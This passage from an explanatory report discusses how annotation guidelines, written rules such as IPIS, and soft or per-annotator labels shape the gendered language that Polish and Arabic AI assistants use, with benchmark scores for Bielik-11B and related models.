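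Annotators could also pick up the masculine from the examples. One sample refusal in the guidelines begins *Jako model językowy zostałem zaprojektowany*, "As a language model, I was designed", with a masculine verb and participle. When every reply to a prompt was unsatisfactory, annotators wrote their own, and anyone who imitated this example would have taught the model to use the masculine. Although the project collected 446 prompts about the model's identity, these dealt with who had created it. The guidelines also say that the model should avoid personifying itself in small talk, but they don't mention verb endings.

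The project's main paper, *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a rule. Its guidelines for writing sample instructions call for neutral forms where possible and otherwise make the masculine the default in responses. This wording could cover both the assistant's "I" and the user's "you". Annotators later also checked replies for gender-neutral phrasing, so they could have marked down a masculine form that the guidelines allowed.

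Screening annotators can also reduce the disagreement that remains. Kocoń and colleagues had annotators label 100 test items before starting work, and only those who agreed closely enough with the experts could continue. This is sensible for checking facts or spelling, but if a developer used it for gendered wording, it would remove people whose taste differs from the experts', and the remaining annotators would agree with each other more than Polish speakers in general do.

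### Training to a written rule

A written rule lets annotators with different preferences produce consistent data, because they apply the rule instead of voting. IPIS is the most detailed Polish test of this approach. It covers nouns for people and the words that agree with them, but not the forms an assistant uses to refer to itself.

The IPIS rule is written as instructions that a developer can also put in a model's prompt. The model should first identify the type of text, then find masculine words that refer to mixed groups, to unspecified people or to women in particular jobs. It should replace these with forms that suit the text and correct every word that agrees with them. Full pairs such as *pacjenci i pacjentki* suit speeches, while shortened forms with an asterisk suit official documents. The model must not change words for actual men or rewrite anything else.

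The researchers trained several models on 23,532 examples and tested them on 5,278 others. Their main score, F1, gives equal weight to precision and recall, whereas the score used for the Arabic rewriting system weighted them unequally. A perfect score is 100. The table shows the results for Bielik-11B, a Polish model.

| Version of the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no rule | 0.52 |
| Untrained, rule in the prompt in Polish | 2.74 |
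| Untrained, rule in the prompt in English | 3.11 |
| Trained on the examples, no rule in the prompt | 68.68 |
| Trained on the examples, rule in the prompt in Polish | 41.22 |
| Trained on the examples, rule in the prompt in English | 58.95 |

The untrained model scored close to zero even with the full rule in its prompt, partly because it changed a lot of text it should have left alone. Training improved its score a lot and lowered its accuracy on a set of Polish exam questions by less than one percentage point. Adding the rule to the trained model's prompt made it perform worse. The training examples had apparently already taught it the rule.

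Wróblewska (2025), in *PolEval 2025 Task 2*, reports on a competition that used the same data. In the rewriting task, the winner trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and reached an F1 of 60.39. The untrained baseline scored 2.86, and the other two entries scored 9.96 and 7.94. In the second task, translation between English and inclusive Polish, the winner did no training but beat every trained model by giving Bielik-11B carefully written instructions with worked examples. The translation task had only 1,728 training examples, so a written rule with good examples may work better when data are scarce. However, the translation winner's prompting approach came last in the rewriting task.

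A developer who scores an assistant against a single approved sentence will mark some good Polish as wrong, because annotators can legitimately disagree. For example, Wróblewska gives the trained Bielik-11B an F1 of 59.85 in rewriting, while the later IPIS results give 68.68. Two other measures of the model's output are identical in both papers, so the texts were probably the same. When two annotators had written different valid versions, the later scoring compared the model's text only with the closer one. That change probably explains most of the nine-point gain.

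F1 measures how closely a model's writing matches the annotators', so a high score doesn't show that readers like the result. The IPIS project did not study how readers react, although its researchers think Poles generally accept feminine nouns and pairs more readily than phrases such as *osoba studencka* ("student person"). If there is a rule, whoever writes it has to settle the disagreement instead of the annotators, and users may still object to the rule.

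### Keeping the minority's labels

Developers can preserve minority views by storing each annotator's answer separately. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) did this in *What Majority Labels Hide* for 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. Detecting sexism is different from choosing a gendered form, but both raise the problem of how to combine conflicting judgements.

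A majority vote gives a comment the same label whether two or all three of its annotators call it sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared this with two alternatives. With **soft labels**, the model learns the proportion of votes, so a two-to-one split becomes a target of two thirds. A **perspectivist** model predicts each annotator's label separately, which also preserves who disagreed.

Models made more errors on comments that divided the annotators. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, and smaller models trained for the task had fairly similar overall scores but made opposite kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged material such as religious advice on modest dress as sexist, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. Soft labels brought the smaller models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but made them less accurate on unanimous ones. Neither alternative reliably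 identified which comments people would dispute.

The choice of annotators also affects the result. Two men and one woman annotated each dialect, so any view that only the woman held would lose the vote. In a first pilot round, Bazaid and Zubiaga selected people by country of residence alone, and some gave very different answers from the rest. They then required annotators to have been born in the country, live there and hold its nationality. This makes sense for studying one community's judgements, but an assistant's Arabic users also include emigrants and people who grew up elsewhere.

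Soft labels fit a detector better than an assistant. A detector can report that a comment is probably sexist, with a score of two thirds. An assistant that reproduced a 60/40 split would use the masculine for itself in three out of five replies and neutral wording in the other two, which would please neither group. Minority labels are more useful to the developers who write the assistant's rules. A developer can reasonably make a form the default if 95 per cent of speakers accept it, but should look for wording that both groups accept, or give users a choice, if only 60 per cent do.

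### Separate rules and user choice

Separate rules for each language remove disagreements that arise only because one rule doesn't fit every language. An instruction to use plural pronouns for one person works in English but sounds unnatural to Russian speakers, and advice on neutral pronouns is pointless in Finnish. Writing, testing and updating dozens of rules takes considerable work. Even then, a language may not be the right unit for a rule. Sitaram and colleagues surveyed German speakers in Germany and Switzerland separately, and Bazaid and Zubiaga wrote separate guidelines for three Arabic dialects.

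Letting users choose how the assistant addresses them can settle disagreements between speakers that no rule for a whole language can, such as the German dispute over the asterisk. If one woman likes the generic masculine and another dislikes it, the assistant can write *listo* to the first and *lista* to the second, and neither has to persuade the other. Choice works less well for text that other people will read. For example, the assistant may need to mention a school's ban on asterisks before using them in a letter to that school.

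Developers still need a default for users who never choose. The most useful evidence would come from showing ordinary users of each language complete replies from an assistant, asking which ones are acceptable, and reporting how the answers split as well as the average. Sitaram and colleagues' ratings of a style guide are a start, but they don't show how people would react to that advice applied in a conversation.
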